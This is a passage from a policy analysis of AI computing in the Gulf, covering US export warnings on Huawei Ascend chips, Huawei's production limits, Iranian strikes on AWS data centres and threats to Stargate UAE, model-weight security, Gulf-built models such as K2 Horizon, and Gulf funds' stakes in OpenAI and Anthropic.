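The United States had also made Huawei's chips risky to buy. On 13 May 2025, the day it announced the end of the Diffusion Rule, BIS warned that using them "risks violating" American export rules. Mondaq explains the legal reasoning. Huawei's factories probably used American technology, or equipment derived from it, so the rules cover the chips even though a Chinese company designed them. BIS saw a "high probability" that someone had sent the designs to the factory, or the finished chips back to Huawei, without the required licence. The rules forbid anyone to buy or use an item knowing that such a violation has occurred.

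A Saudi buyer would therefore have to ask Huawei for proof of the licences, which Huawei probably could not provide, or apply to BIS for a waiver. BIS made an exception for taking chips apart or testing them to find out what they can do. The first version of the guidance covered use "anywhere in the world". After Beijing protested, the Commerce Department removed those words but kept the threat of penalties.

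The warning is most effective against companies that also want American chips. Humain would be foolish to risk a licence for 35,000 GB300s by buying 3,000 older Ascends. If Washington had refused Humain any licence, the company would have had less to lose, although fines or a place on the Entity List could still have hurt it. This supports a modest version of Sacks's argument, because continuing to sell gives the United States something to withhold.

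### How many chips Huawei makes

Estimates of Huawei's 2025 output differ by a factor of four, largely because only some count the dies it had stockpiled. Huawei had obtained about 2.9 million Ascend dies, the pieces of silicon that do the calculations, from TSMC. The Trump administration's estimate of 200,000 chips left these out. SemiAnalysis included them in its projection of 805,000, according to The Decoder. Just Security's *What Comes Next After Trump’s AI Deals in the Gulf* cites public reports of 300,000 Ascend 910Bs and 100,000 910Cs. For 2026, Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will make 1.5 million chips, and RCR Wireless' *Huawei to double output of Ascend AI chips* describes a production plan reported by Bloomberg.

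| Source of estimate | Chips made in 2025 | Chips made in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Trump administration | 200,000, without the stockpile | |
| Reports cited by Just Security | 400,000 | |
| SemiAnalysis | 805,000 | |
| Epoch AI | 800,000 | 1.5 million |
| Huawei's plan, according to Bloomberg | | 600,000 910Cs, and up to 1.6 million dies for all models |

The last row looks lower than Epoch AI's estimate partly because a 910C contains two dies and the plan dates from 2025. Epoch AI expects half of the 2026 total to be a newer chip, the Ascend 950PR, which uses slower memory that is easier to get.

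The 1.5 million chips that Epoch AI estimates for Huawei have about as much processing power as 880,000 H100s. Epoch AI expects Nvidia to ship 5.9 million chips in the same year, equal to 23 million H100s, so Huawei's output would be less than 4% of Nvidia's, or at most 6% at the extremes of Epoch AI's uncertainty.

Huawei would have had to give up about 30% of that output to match the licences that G42 and Humain received in November 2025. Matching the UAE's draft quota, if it were filled with 500,000 B200s a year, would have taken more than Huawei's entire output. On 23 November 2026 the United States announced that it had approved 300,000 advanced chips for Qatar, according to The Wall Street Journal's *Israel, Qatar to Get Up to 500,000 U.S.-Made Chips Combined* (2026). Up to 200,000 are for data centres owned by American companies, and the rest are for Qai, the Qatari state company.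 If all 300,000 are B300s, they are equivalent to about a million H100s, more than Huawei's estimated output for the year. The approved chips have not been delivered, and Nvidia may need years to ship them.

### How the chips and systems compare

Huawei's newest chip, the Ascend 950, performs about half as many operations per second as Nvidia's H100 from 2022. Nvidia's B300 is nearly seven times as fast as the Ascend. The gap is smaller per dollar. Epoch AI assumes prices of $20,000 for the 950DT, the version with faster memory, and $40,000 for the B300. At those prices, the B300 provides 3.4 times as much computing power per dollar, but the two chips provide equal memory bandwidth per dollar. A chip generating a model's answers spends much of its time reading weights from memory, so the 950DT could be a reasonable purchase for serving users.

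Huawei compensates for weak chips by connecting more of them. Its Atlas 950 SuperPoD links up to 8,192 chips, while Nvidia's standard rack links 72. But about 1,200 Nvidia B300s, which would fit in 17 racks, would match the whole SuperPoD's peak computing speed. All the chips in an Nvidia rack can exchange data at full speed, whereas distant chips in the SuperPoD share connections that can become congested, so its performance depends on how well the software divides up the work.

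These large systems also use much more electricity for the same work, according to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei shelves global AI chip rollout as China's own demand outstrips supply*. This might matter less in the Gulf than in Europe, since Gulf electricity is cheap. But the Abu Dhabi campus already needs new power plants, and each plant would support less computing if the chips were less efficient.

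Software is another obstacle to training models on Huawei's chips. DeepSeek tried to train its R2 model on Ascend chips, but Epoch AI reports that it could not complete a training run, even with help from Huawei engineers, and went back to Nvidia. G42 and Humain have less experience training large models, so they would probably have struggled more. The situation may be improving. Huawei's rotating chairman, Eric Xu, expects many Chinese developers to begin training on 950DT systems in 2027, according to Boursorama's *Huawei affirme que la demande en puces d'IA dépasse l'offre*.

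### Demand inside China

Any Huawei chips good enough for the Gulf would also have had buyers in China. Chinese demand exceeded a million AI processors in 2025, according to the estimate in the Bloomberg article. In September 2026 Xu said Huawei did "not have enough capacity to even satisfy the demand in China" and had no plan for a full expansion abroad. He said it was supplying limited quantities to some countries with particularly strong demand, but did not name them.

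Prices support his account. *华为AI芯片，不够卖了* (2026), an article on the Chinese business site Huxiu, cites a Reuters report that the price quoted for the 950DT had risen by 20% to 50% in two months. The price of the 950PR had risen from about 60,000 yuan at the start of the year to more than 80,000, or roughly $12,000. Chinese developers were also renting American chips in Southeast Asia, which would make little sense if Huawei had plenty to sell them.

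ChinaTalk points out that every chip China sent to the UAE or Saudi Arabia would be one fewer in China. This weakens Sacks's argument as it applies to the AI race. If Huawei shipped 100,000 Ascend 950s to Riyadh, Nvidia would lose a customer, but Chinese developers would lose computing power equal to about 50,000 H100s, roughly 6% of Huawei's 2026 output. Huawei could not quickly use the revenue to replace those chips, because memory supply, not demand, limits its production. Beijing might accept the loss to gain influence in the Gulf, but more likely for a few thousand chips than for a few hundred thousand.

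### What could change by 2030

Huawei may not have many more chips to spare in 2028 than it has now. Its production depends on high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of memory chips that sit beside the processor. Chinese companies bought a large stock of foreign HBM before US export controls took effect in December 2024, and Epoch AI expects that stock to run out in 2026. With only Chinese-made HBM, Huawei could produce the equivalent of about 1 million H100s in 2028, little more than its 2026 total and about 1% of what Nvidia might make. Smuggled memory, or more chips designed around ordinary memory, would raise the figure.

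Manufacturing capacity could be another limit. SemiAnalysis forecast that SMIC, China's leading chip manufacturer, would be able to process 80,000 advanced wafers a month in 2027, and that 20,000 or fewer would be enough for millions of Ascend dies. But according to Huxiu, Richard Yu, a senior Huawei executive, has since acknowledged that China's advanced production lines cannot meet the demand for both phone and AI chips. The Straits Times' *New US AI and data centre curbs threaten South-east Asia’s tech ambitions* reports that new American rules also bar Chinese chip designers from using foreign manufacturers such as TSMC and Samsung. Huawei's Chinese rivals could then turn to SMIC too, leaving less capacity for Ascend.

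The outlook for 2030 is less certain. In an optimistic case for Chinese memory production, Epoch AI calculates that Huawei could make the equivalent of 12 million to 18 million H100s that year. Nvidia would still be far ahead, but Huawei does not have to match Nvidia's total to win a Gulf customer. Matching the planned computing power of Stargate UAE, equivalent to about 2 million H100s, would take two years of Huawei's output at the 2028 rate, but only 11% to 17% of its 2030 output in the optimistic case. Whether Huawei could spare that much depends on how fast Chinese demand grows by then.

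So the officials who wanted to win customers early were worried about something that could happen, but not for several years. American chips sold in 2025 will be due for replacement by about 2030, when Huawei might have more to offer. The earlier sales would keep Huawei out only if customers found it hard to switch from the software and services used with American chips.

### Chinese cloud services and open models

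Chinese companies already compete in the Gulf without exporting AI chips in bulk. Huawei opened a cloud data centre in Riyadh in September 2023 to serve government departments and AI applications, as part of a planned $400 million investment, according to Verdict's *Huawei to open data centre in Saudi Arabia after chip breakthrough*. It introduced an Arabic version of its Pangu model at the launch, the South China Morning Post reported. Since December 2024, Saudi government bodies have been able to buy Huawei's cloud services directly under a national framework agreement, according to Zawya. Amazon expects to open its first full Saudi cloud region only in December 2026, more than three years after Huawei, according to the Saudi communications ministry's *AWS to Launch First Cloud Infrastructure Region in Saudi Arabia in December* (2026).

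Huawei announced its investment in February 2023, months before the American chip restrictions reached the Gulf, so the restrictions did not cause it. Relaxing them has not driven Chinese companies out. Tencent was expanding its cloud infrastructure in Riyadh in November 2026 (Jambi, 2026). Fast Company (2025) called the Gulf's existing ties to China a glaring problem with Sacks's argument. Gulf governments have bought from both the United States and China for years, and access to American chips gives them little reason to stop buying from China.

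Huawei can also rent out its best chips without sending them abroad. Overseas customers have been able to use clusters of Ascend 950s through its cloud since 30 November 2026, according to TechNode's *Huawei Cloud brings Ascend 950 AI computing service to overseas markets* (2026). Earlier that month, a 1 billion yuan (about $150 million) cluster of 950DTs for foreign customers opened in a southern Chinese city, according to ServerNews' *Huawei представила первый «экспортный» ИИ-кластер на базе ускорителей Ascend 950DT* (2026). Spending all of that money on chips at $20,000 each would buy 7,500, equivalent to fewer than 4,000 H100s.

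The distance would matter to few Gulf users other than ministries that want their data and machines inside their own borders. Huawei needs to sell equipment to serve those ministries, and it is still trying to. It plans to present its Atlas systems to customers at a forum on 8 December during GITEX, a technology fair in Dubai, according to Gulf News' *Beyond chatbots*.

Running Chinese open-weight models, such as the DeepSeek models that interest Aramco, requires even less from China, because they also run on American chips. Just Security suggests that Beijing could encourage countries to run them on small clusters of Huawei chips instead, until users come to depend on Chinese technology. A few thousand chips could be enough.

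But a customer that uses open models is also fairly free to change chip suppliers. DeepSeek has published tools that let programmers use the same Python commands on Nvidia and Ascend chips, according to Huxiu, which reduces the work of switching between them. If switching becomes easy, an early sale by Huawei or Nvidia would not tie a Gulf buyer to China or America for long. Washington would then have to offer better chips in each generation to keep its influence in the Gulf.

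## Iranian attacks and the security of Gulf data centres

Gulf data centres are within range of Iranian missiles and drones, regardless of who makes their chips. Iran hit Amazon's data centres in the UAE and Bahrain in March 2026, and struck Bahrain again in April and July. It has also threatened Stargate UAE by name. These attacks make Gulf computing power more expensive to protect and less valuable to developers. Developers also have to guard against theft of their models, and spreading buildings out to survive missiles can make theft easier.

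### The strikes on Amazon

Amazon's cloud business, AWS, groups its data centres into regions and divides each region into availability zones, which have separate buildings and power supplies. A customer that keeps copies of its systems in two zones should be able to keep operating if one fails. Mike Chapple, who teaches IT at the University of Notre Dame, told Fortune (2026) that losing a single data centre would matter little to Amazon, but losing several in a zone could leave too little capacity to handle the workload.

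The war began on 28 February with American and Israeli airstrikes on Iran, which retaliated against Gulf states that host American forces. At about 4.30 p.m. in the UAE on 1 March, "objects" struck a data centre in mec1-az2, one of Amazon's three Emirati zones, and started a fire, according to the AWS notice quoted by 404 Media. Firefighters shut off the power, including the generators. AWS later blamed drones. Goel (2026) reported in *Amazon Web Services' data centres in UAE, Bahrain damaged by drone strikes* that they had hit two of the three Emirati zones directly, and that another had damaged a site in Bahrain by landing nearby. Water from the firefighting caused further damage.

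The strikes disrupted basic Amazon services that other software runs on. The National's *Drone strikes damage Amazon data centres in UAE and Bahrain, disrupting services* (2026) lists EC2 (rented servers), S3 (file storage), the databases DynamoDB and RDS, and Lambda, which runs customers' code on demand. The console customers use to manage their accounts also had problems. Several Emirati banks, including Emirates NBD and First Abu Dhabi Bank, had outages at the same time, but it is unclear whether the damage to Amazon's data centres caused them.

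AWS first estimated that restoring power and connections would take at least a day. By 30 April it expected recovery to take several months. On 15 September it announced that it could not restore anything held only in mec1-az2, one of its three Emirati zones, according to Help Net Security's *Iranian strikes on AWS facilities left customer data beyond recovery* (2026). Work continued on the other two. The loss in Bahrain was larger. AWS could not restore anything held only in that region, because the damage had spread across several zones and exceeded what the design could withstand. Most customers in both countries had already moved elsewhere.

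Iran had hit Bahrain repeatedly. Bahrain's interior ministry confirmed that a strike on 1 April started a fire at an AWS facility, according to News On AIR's *Iran strikes Amazon Web Services facility in Bahrain* (2026). The loss of a second availability zone that month took AWS's whole Bahrain region offline. In July Iran's Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps claimed to have destroyed Amazon's infrastructure in Bahrain with cruise missiles. The conflict monitor ACLED recorded hits on 18 and 21 July at Askar, where the telecoms company Batelco hosts AWS equipment, and on 24 July at Zallaq. Bloomberg found damage at both sites in European satellite images, but the images did not show how much, according to Clubic's *D'après les images satellite, l’Iran a bien détruit les data centers d’Amazon*.

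The July strikes probably interrupted few services. The database company MongoDB had already warned customers in *Impaired Cluster Operations* that their Bahrain systems were not working and could not be moved. But the strikes may have destroyed equipment that Amazon still hoped to recover. The Gulf had few AI chips in March, so the attacks probably had little direct effect on frontier developers.

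Later damage will be hard for outsiders to assess. The US government asked the American satellite companies Planet Labs and Vantor to limit the images of the region that they release. The investigative group Bellingcat also found evidence that Emirati authorities had repeatedly played down the damage from Iranian drones, according to DW. An official assurance that a data centre is unharmed is therefore weak evidence on its own.

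### The threats to Stargate UAE

On 3 April an IRGC general, Ebrahim Zolfaghari, published a video with satellite images of the Stargate site and the message "Nothing stays hidden to our sight", according to Small Wars Journal's *Iran’s Stargate Threat* (2026). W.Media's *Iran directly threatens Stargate UAE* (2026) reports that Iran threatened to attack the campus if the United States attacked Iranian power plants. The IRGC had already named 18 technology companies as "legitimate targets", including Nvidia, Oracle, Cisco and G42.

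Two people confirmed to Reuters that the campus is near Al Dhafra Air Base, which hosts American troops and which Iran has targeted during the war. The base probably brings air defences closer to the campus, but it also gives Iran another reason to fire in that direction. The IRGC justified one of its attacks on Amazon in Bahrain by claiming that the data centre supplied intelligence to the American military. It could make a similar claim about any American cloud company with military customers.

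A ceasefire agreement signed in June soon broke down. In October Mohsen Rezaei, the secretary of Iran's Supreme National Security Council, threatened undersea cables, data centres and AI facilities in the Gulf if the war resumed, according to Ajker Patrika's *Iran Threatens Gulf Oil, Data and AI Infrastructure*. Cutting the cables could isolate a data centre without damaging it. On 30 November Rezaei told CNN that Iran would target the data centres American companies are building in the region, and that this would cause a crisis in the United States worse than the one in 1929 (WSVN's *Iran's top security official vows to inflict 'economic crisis'*).

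That prediction is far-fetched. As Gulf News' *Iran threatens to turn America’s AI boom into an economic nightmare* points out, Rezaei gave no evidence for it, and the International Energy Agency expects the United States to have around half of the global data centre market by 2030. Nobody has confirmed that chips are running at Stargate UAE. A threat could still make lenders charge more or make OpenAI hesitate to move important work there.

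### Smaller sites, underground halls and air defences

Emirati officials began reviewing their plans soon after the first attacks. Four of the six unnamed people who spoke to Reuters in September said the 5-gigawatt campus would probably become a network of data centres across the UAE. Officials are considering putting some halls underground and storing the most sensitive data, such as the military's, inside mountains in the north and northeast. The new design would include drone and missile interceptors, electronic jamming, blast-resistant concrete, and backup power and cooling.

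Duplicate power and cooling matter because an attacker can stop a data centre without hitting the chips. AI servers overheat within minutes if their cooling fails, and the fire of 1 March showed that emergency crews may have to turn off the generators too.

Reuters could not establish how close the dispersal plan was to approval, or how it would affect costs and dates. G42 said that work on the campus was progressing as planned and that it continuously reviewed the details. Work on the first phase is likely to continue at the existing site, with some added protection. Dispersal would therefore mainly protect buildings that have not been built yet, while the first two would stay at the location Iran has published.

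Spreading computing capacity across several sites costs more because each site needs its own grid connection, cooling plant, backup generators and guards. Ordinary security is a small part of the total. Fences, gatehouses and vehicle barriers cost $5 million to $20 million, and advanced security can take up to 5% of construction costs, according to consultants cited by EnterpriseAM. Five per cent of Stargate UAE's full $30 billion cost would be $1.5 billion, though the consultants were probably not counting the chips. Fences do not protect against missiles, and no public estimate covers the cost of the underground halls or the air defences.

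### Training across several sites

Splitting a cluster across sites can also slow the training of large models. The chips process different parts of a batch of text at the same time, then combine their corrections to the model's weights before starting the next batch. For a model with a trillion weights, at two bytes per weight, the corrections come to 2 terabytes. 100,000 modern chips could do the calculations for a batch in a few seconds, but a link carrying one terabit a second would take 16 seconds to send the corrections from one site to another, so most of the chips would be idle most of the time.

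Clubic's *Guerre en Iran* concludes that a dispersed cluster often does less useful work for the same money because its links add delay and have limited capacity. In a country as small as the UAE, capacity is probably the bigger problem. A signal crosses 200 kilometres of optical fibre in about a millisecond, which is acceptable if data is exchanged every few seconds. Chips that exchange data many times within each batch still have to be close together.

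Developers can reduce the penalty with faster links, or with methods that exchange corrections less often. Google trained its first Gemini Ultra model across several data centres, but it had its own network for the purpose. The size of the sites also matters, because a 1-gigawatt site could hold half a million chips and do very large training runs alone, whereas a 50-megawatt site would hold only 25,000.

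Serving users is much easier to split across sites than training is. One copy of a model usually fits in a single rack or less, and each copy can answer requests independently. If a missile destroys one site, the operator can redirect users to another site with spare chips. The more the UAE disperses its data centres, the more they will suit serving users rather than frontier training.

### Theft of model weights

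A missile that destroys a data centre does not destroy the model, because the developer has other copies. But someone who steals a copy of the weights can run the model for as long as it is useful, and the developer may never find out.

Jesse Marks, who runs the firm Rihla Research & Advisory, told EnterpriseAM that whoever controls a data centre can in theory see what runs inside it. But stolen drives are useless if the developer has encrypted them and keeps the keys elsewhere. A running model is harder to protect, because the chip has to decrypt the weights to calculate with them. Recent Nvidia chips can keep the data encrypted until it reaches the processor, but someone with enough time in the building could replace parts, tamper with servers or attack the system that releases the keys. In 2025 academic researchers broke similar protections on Intel and AMD processors with cheap devices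 attached to the memory.

A host government has more time and more ways to get in than an ordinary intruder. It can order a local company to admit its agents, or recruit people who already work there. Khazna's employees, who would probably run the buildings at Stargate UAE, could get close to the machines without any passwords. Limits on network speed, which the Diffusion Rule relied on, would not stop someone from carrying out a few terabytes of data on a drive.

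An attack could make theft easier. Firefighters, soldiers and repair crews might enter a damaged building while its cameras and electronic locks have no power. Contractors would then remove broken servers that may still hold data. Spreading servers across more sites adds to the problem, because every site that serves a model needs a complete copy of the weights and would therefore need its own guards and background checks.

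The US government has published little about how Gulf sites must protect model weights. The Diffusion Rule's detailed requirements never took effect, and the Commerce Department has not released the security conditions in the 2025 licences for G42 and Humain. G42's proposed monitoring system would show American officials who is using its chips, but it would not stop an employee from copying a model.

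Outside experts have asked for much more. Patel and colleagues wanted guards and staff checks in Abu Dhabi. Researchers at the RAND Corporation, who proposed five levels of security for model weights in 2024, also recommended keeping few copies of the weights and giving few people access to them. They judged that keeping out the most capable states would take years of investment and probably help from American national security agencies. Keeping those states out would be harder in Abu Dhabi than in Texas, because American agencies cannot investigate Emirati staff as thoroughly or control the land around the building.

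The UAE itself has good reasons not to steal model weights. It would risk losing access to future chips, and its funds own shares in the companies it would be stealing from. China has no such stake, so a Chinese agent on a data centre's staff is probably a greater danger than an Emirati order to hand over a model. A cautious developer could keep its newest models at home and serve older ones from the Gulf. This would limit the damage from a theft, but it would also reduce what the Gulf adds to frontier research.

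### What computing power at risk is worth

Nobody has published odds that Iran will destroy a particular data centre. DW reports that the UAE has between 35 and 58 data centres in operation, so the two that Iran struck directly in March 2026 were 3% to 6% of the total. The risk for Stargate UAE could be higher than this, because Iran has named it as a target, or lower, because the figure comes from a year of war and the site may get better defences.

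If the chips would be useful for five years, a 3% chance of destruction each year would reduce the computing a developer should expect from them by about 7%, compared with the same chips at a safe site. A 10% annual chance would reduce it by about a fifth. Opening a Gulf data centre a year before its American alternative would roughly make up for even the larger loss. The expected loss is therefore a stronger objection to placing chips in the Gulf if they could have run in the United States immediately than if they would have had to wait for electricity.

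These averages understate the problem, because a war could shut several sites in the same week. A developer with a third of its chips in the Gulf would have to stop training runs or turn users away while it looked for replacements. Its rivals outside the region, including those in China, would keep working. The developer could resume training from a saved copy of the model only if it had enough chips elsewhere.

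American hyperscalers are better prepared for attacks than Gulf developers because they can move work to their other regions. Marks notes that a state running its own systems has fewer places to move its work. Some governments are interested in "digital embassies", which are data centres abroad that remain under the home country's law. Estonia has one in Luxembourg, but no Gulf state has one yet. G42's cloud company, Core42, is expanding a site in New York from 18 to 60 megawatts. This would give it some capacity out of Iran's range, though very little compared with the Abu Dhabi plan.

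Political economist June Park told EnterpriseAM that it is valid to debate whether a site's exposure to attack should affect access to chips. So far, Washington has given the UAE easier access despite that exposure, as a reward for the country's part in the war.

Construction has also continued despite the war. Contractors have enclosed Stargate UAE's first two buildings, and Amazon is replacing its damaged equipment in the UAE and promises an update on Bahrain in early 2027. AI infrastructure specialist Mohammed Soliman compares the Gulf to Ukraine, which has kept building computing infrastructure under Russian attack. The comparison suggests that companies can operate during a war, but Ukraine also protected its government data in 2022 by copying much of it to cloud data centres abroad. A developer can copy a model abroad in the same way, but it can't move the chips out of Abu Dhabi.

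## Gulf models and Gulf money

Gulf developers' models have improved quickly but have not reached the frontier. Gulf governments have come closer to the frontier as investors, because their funds own shares in leading American developers.

### K2 Horizon

The strongest Gulf model with published results comes from the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence (MBZUAI), a state university in Abu Dhabi. On 3 September 2026 it released K2 Horizon, a family of six models ranging from 0.9 billion to 375 billion weights, according to WAM's *MBZUAI's Institute of Foundation Models launches K2 Horizon* (2026). The largest uses only 23 billion of its weights for each token, so running it takes much less computing power than its size suggests.

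MBZUAI trained the models from scratch on Nvidia H200s. The technical report, *K2-Horizon* (2026), says the largest model was trained on 15.1 trillion tokens of text, then on about 1.9 trillion tokens of more carefully chosen material. About 10 trillion tokens of the family's training text are synthetic, and other companies' models generated much of it. Alibaba's Qwen3 and OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS generated worked solutions to about 250 million maths problems. For the final stage of training, two other Chinese models, DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Kimi K3, supplied most of the examples of how to carry out long tasks.

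A year earlier MBZUAI depended on China more directly. Its first reasoning model, described in *K2-Think* (2025), was a fine-tuned version of Alibaba's Qwen2.5-32B. In January 2026 MBZUAI, G42 and the chip company Cerebras released a successor with 70 billion weights, built on the university's own base model, and called it "fully sovereign" (MBZUAI 2026). That is true of the weights, but a developer that learns from other companies' models has to wait for those models to improve, which makes it easier to follow the frontier than to lead it. MBZUAI reduces this dependence with reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and a program scores the results.

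The technical report compares K2 Horizon with Chinese and American models on the same tests:

| Test | K2 Horizon 375B | GLM-5.2 (China, 753B) | Qwen3.8 27B (China) | GPT-5.6 Luna (US) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 (command-line tasks) | 70.2 | 77.9 | 79.8 | 80.9 |
| τ³-Banking (customer service) | 34.0 | 34.6 | 48.0 | 31.1 |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 87.3 | 89.5 | 90.5 | 91.1 |
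| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 32.0 | 41.1 | 33.9 | 39.5 |
| CritPt (research physics) | 8.6 | 20.9 | 5.4 | 20.6 |

K2 Horizon is best at using software tools but much weaker at advanced science. On Toolathlon, which tests tool use, it scored 65.3, ahead of GLM-5.2 and close to GPT-5.6 Luna. The American models in the report are not the best available. Claude Sonnet 5, for example, is in the third of Anthropic's four tiers.

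The comparison with Qwen3.8 27B is the least flattering. The report compares it with MBZUAI's 32-billion-weight model, but Qwen also beats the 375-billion-weight flagship on six of the nine tests run on both. Qwen and the flagship do a similar amount of calculation per token, so the difference probably comes from how Alibaba trained its model. Qwen's result also surprised people outside the Gulf. Willison (2026) noted in August that it scored within a point of the far larger GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro on the Intelligence Index, a combined score from the testing company Artificial Analysis.

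Artificial Analysis' *Análisis de inteligencia, rendimiento y precio de K2 Horizon 375B A23B* gives K2 Horizon 31 points on the index, well above the median of 18 for open models of similar size. Qwen scored 52 in August, but Artificial Analysis sometimes revises the index, so the two scores may not be comparable.

MBZUAI's small models are closer than its flagship to the best of their size. The 7-billion-parameter model solved 72.4% of the software problems in SWE-bench Verified, against 50.8% for Alibaba's Qwen3.5 9B, although Qwen3.5 is an older generation than the model that beat the flagship. The university has also published the training data and code, which most developers keep private. Chinese and American developers are equally free to use them, so computing power spent on K2 Horizon gives neither side much of an advantage.

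### Arabic models from TII, G42 and Humain

Other Gulf developers concentrate on Arabic. Abu Dhabi's Technology Innovation Institute (TII), a government research centre, released three small models in October 2026. Two of them transcribe speech and read Arabic documents. The third, Falcon-Emirati, has 7 billion parameters and handles the Emirati dialect. TII built it on its own Falcon-H1-Arabic, using Emirati texts and synthetic data. Falcon-Emirati scored 84.83% on a test of Emirati expressions, heritage and poetry, more than any other open model TII tried, according to Gulf News' *New Abu Dhabi AI models speak Emirati, transcribe six languages*.

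The 34-billion-parameter version of Falcon-H1-Arabic is competitive in Arabic generally. *State-of-the-Art Arabic Language Modeling with Sparse MoE Fine-Tuning and Chain-of-Thought Distillation* (2026) gives it an average of 74.9 on a public Arabic leaderboard. The leader, an adapted version of Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B, scored 75.9. Someone who adapts a free Chinese model can therefore do about as well in Arabic as a well-funded Gulf laboratory.

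G42's newest Arabic-English models are the Jais 2 family. *Jais 2* (2026) reports that a general Falcon model with 34 billion weights averaged 46.6 over 22 tests, slightly above Qwen2.5-32B at 46.1 and Meta's Llama 3.1 70B at 45.8. Both of those competitors are old models, dating from 2024.

Humain develops ALLaM, an Arabic model that began at the Saudi Data & AI Authority. Some early versions started from Meta's Llama 2. Few independent results for ALLaM exist. In *Cultural Benchmarking of LLMs in Standard and Dialectal Arabic Dialogues* (2026), the 7-billion-parameter version correctly answered about half of the questions about dialogues in standard Arabic, where guessing would score a third. GPT-5 correctly answered more than 90%. GPT-5 is presumably far larger, but Google's Gemma 2, with 9 billion parameters, also did clearly better than ALLaM. Humain's plans for hundreds of thousands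 of chips are therefore much further along than its published models.

### What the developers lack besides chips

The published models took little computing power to train. Assuming six operations per active weight for each token, the largest K2 Horizon model took about 2.5 × 10²⁴ operations, and all six together took about 9 × 10²⁴. The total is 3% of the computing needed for a training run a thousand times the size of GPT-3's. The chips that BIS licensed for G42 in November 2025 could repeat all six runs in about three days. At $3 an hour for each H200, the runs would have cost around $20 million, not counting staff, experiments, reinforcement learning or producing synthetic data.

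Gulf training runs have also grown slowly. TII's Falcon 180B, released in 2023, took about 3.8 × 10²⁴ operations, more than K2 Horizon's largest model. Frontier runs have grown at least tenfold since Falcon's release. Timing may partly explain this, because large chip shipments reached the UAE only in 2026 and OpenAI will use the first big cluster. But TII does not seem to want to compete on scale. Its chief AI researcher, Hakim Hacid, presents Falcon as proof that good models don't require vast computing resources, according to WAM's *UAE research innovations strengthen national AI capabilities* (2026).

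Experienced researchers are harder to get than chips. MBZUAI's model-building institute, founded in May 2025, has laboratories in Abu Dhabi, Paris and Silicon Valley, and one of the two contacts for the K2 Horizon report runs the Silicon Valley laboratory. The laboratories abroad let the university hire people who would not move to the Gulf, but they also leave some of the researchers behind the UAE's best model in the United States, where OpenAI and Anthropic can hire them away.

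The developers also lack large customers, even at home. On 2 November 2026 the Abu Dhabi oil company ADNOC agreed to use OpenAI's models to plan production and manage its business. The state fund Mubadala agreed to use them to analyse investments, and the Abu Dhabi government began a project with OpenAI to make its rules readable by AI systems, according to UA.News' *From Oil to Artificial Intelligence* (2026). ADNOC already has an AI system with 70 billion weights built around its own data, so it evidently thought OpenAI's models offered something its own system didn't. These decisions make sense for ADNOC and Mubadala, but they give OpenAI the revenue and the experience of difficult commercial work that a local developer would need to improve.

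The Gulf states have money, electricity and political commitment. If G42 kept a large cluster for several years and hired a few hundred good researchers, it could train a model much closer to the frontier. For now, the region's funds are investing far more in American developers than the known cost of training K2 Horizon.

### What Gulf funds own

MGX has bought shares in OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI. *MGX AI fund hits $50bn as Abu Dhabi courts outsiders* (Dina, 2026) reported in June that MGX had raised nearly $50 billion, including its first money from outside investors, and was already spending it on AI developers, chips and data centres. Humain's $3 billion stake in xAI is now a small share of SpaceX.

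The Qatar Investment Authority joined more than a dozen other firms in Anthropic's $13 billion funding round of September 2025, which valued the company at $183 billion. Semafor's *Qatar invests in Anthropic’s record $13B funding round* (2025) reports that the fund liked Anthropic's position in business software and programming, and that it sees language models as infrastructure for other applications, much like mobile networks. MGX co-led a $30 billion round in February 2026 at a valuation of $380 billion. Investment vehicles linked to Mubadala and to IHC, an Abu Dhabi conglomerate, also own shares in Anthropic. The company raised another $65 billion in May, and ABC Money's *Anthropic IPO Filing Edges Closer as $965bn AI Giant Submits S-1 Draft* (2026) names ten lead investors in that round, none from the Gulf.

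Anthropic's public filing for a stock market listing, released on 26 October 2026, does not show how much of the company any Gulf fund owns. A company has to name only shareholders who own at least 5%, and EnterpriseAM reported that no Gulf investor owns that much. At the $1.5 trillion to $1.75 trillion valuation that existing investors expected, a fund could own more than $70 billion of shares without appearing in the filing.

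The actual shareholdings are probably much smaller. Investors in the February round together bought less than 8% of Anthropic, and MGX was one of many. If MGX put up a tenth of the money, it spent $3 billion and received about 0.8% of the company. At a valuation of $1.5 trillion, those shares would be worth about $11 billion after dilution from the new shares sold in May. Qatar's shares would be worth about seven times what they were worth in September 2025. Profits like these would explain the investments without any political motive.

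OpenAI may soon take more Gulf money. Emirati funds including MGX have discussed investing up to $10 billion in a round of at least $30 billion (Ludlow, Torrence and colleagues, *OpenAI in talks with UAE funds, BlackRock for $30 billion funding round*). The investors had not signed anything, and the terms could change. At the planned valuation of $1.4 trillion before the new money, $10 billion would buy about 0.7% of OpenAI.

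### Whether small stakes bring influence

Such stakes give a fund almost no formal control. At Anthropic, the seven founders control a single special share with 50.1% of the votes on most matters, and an independent trust elects most of the board, according to International Business Times' *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns of Uninsurable Catastrophic AI Incident*. Strategic partners mostly hold non-voting shares. Daily Sabah's *Anthropic's IPO* reports that Anthropic has argued it needs to keep control and capital in fewer hands to reduce the risks of AI. At OpenAI, a non-profit foundation appoints the board.

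A fund might still learn something from its shares, because large investors in private companies usually see accounts and plans that outsiders don't, and MGX has invested in three competitors. But owning shares does not entitle an investor to a developer's weights or research. A US government committee can also review a foreign investor's stake in a sensitive technology company, even a small one, if it comes with a board seat or access to unpublished technical information. A stock market listing reduces the advantage further, because listed companies have to publish their main financial results.

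The hope of future investment is a better source of influence for the Gulf states. In July 2025 WIRED published a message to staff from Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, explaining why the company would seek Gulf money after refusing Saudi investment the year before. He disliked the idea of enriching authoritarian governments, but thought Anthropic would find it hard to stay at the frontier without the region's capital, which he put at $100 billion or more. He distinguished taking money from building large training clusters in the Gulf, which he still opposed because they could give those governments military power or leverage over democracies.

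Amodei also saw that an investor who might join the next round has some soft power over a company that needs the money, and could ask for a data centre in return. He proposed finding out how much Anthropic could raise without such concessions and refusing if investors asked for them. The distinction between Gulf investment and Gulf data centres is sound, since a shareholder in Abu Dhabi can't switch off a cluster in Texas, but it holds only if the company can afford to refuse.

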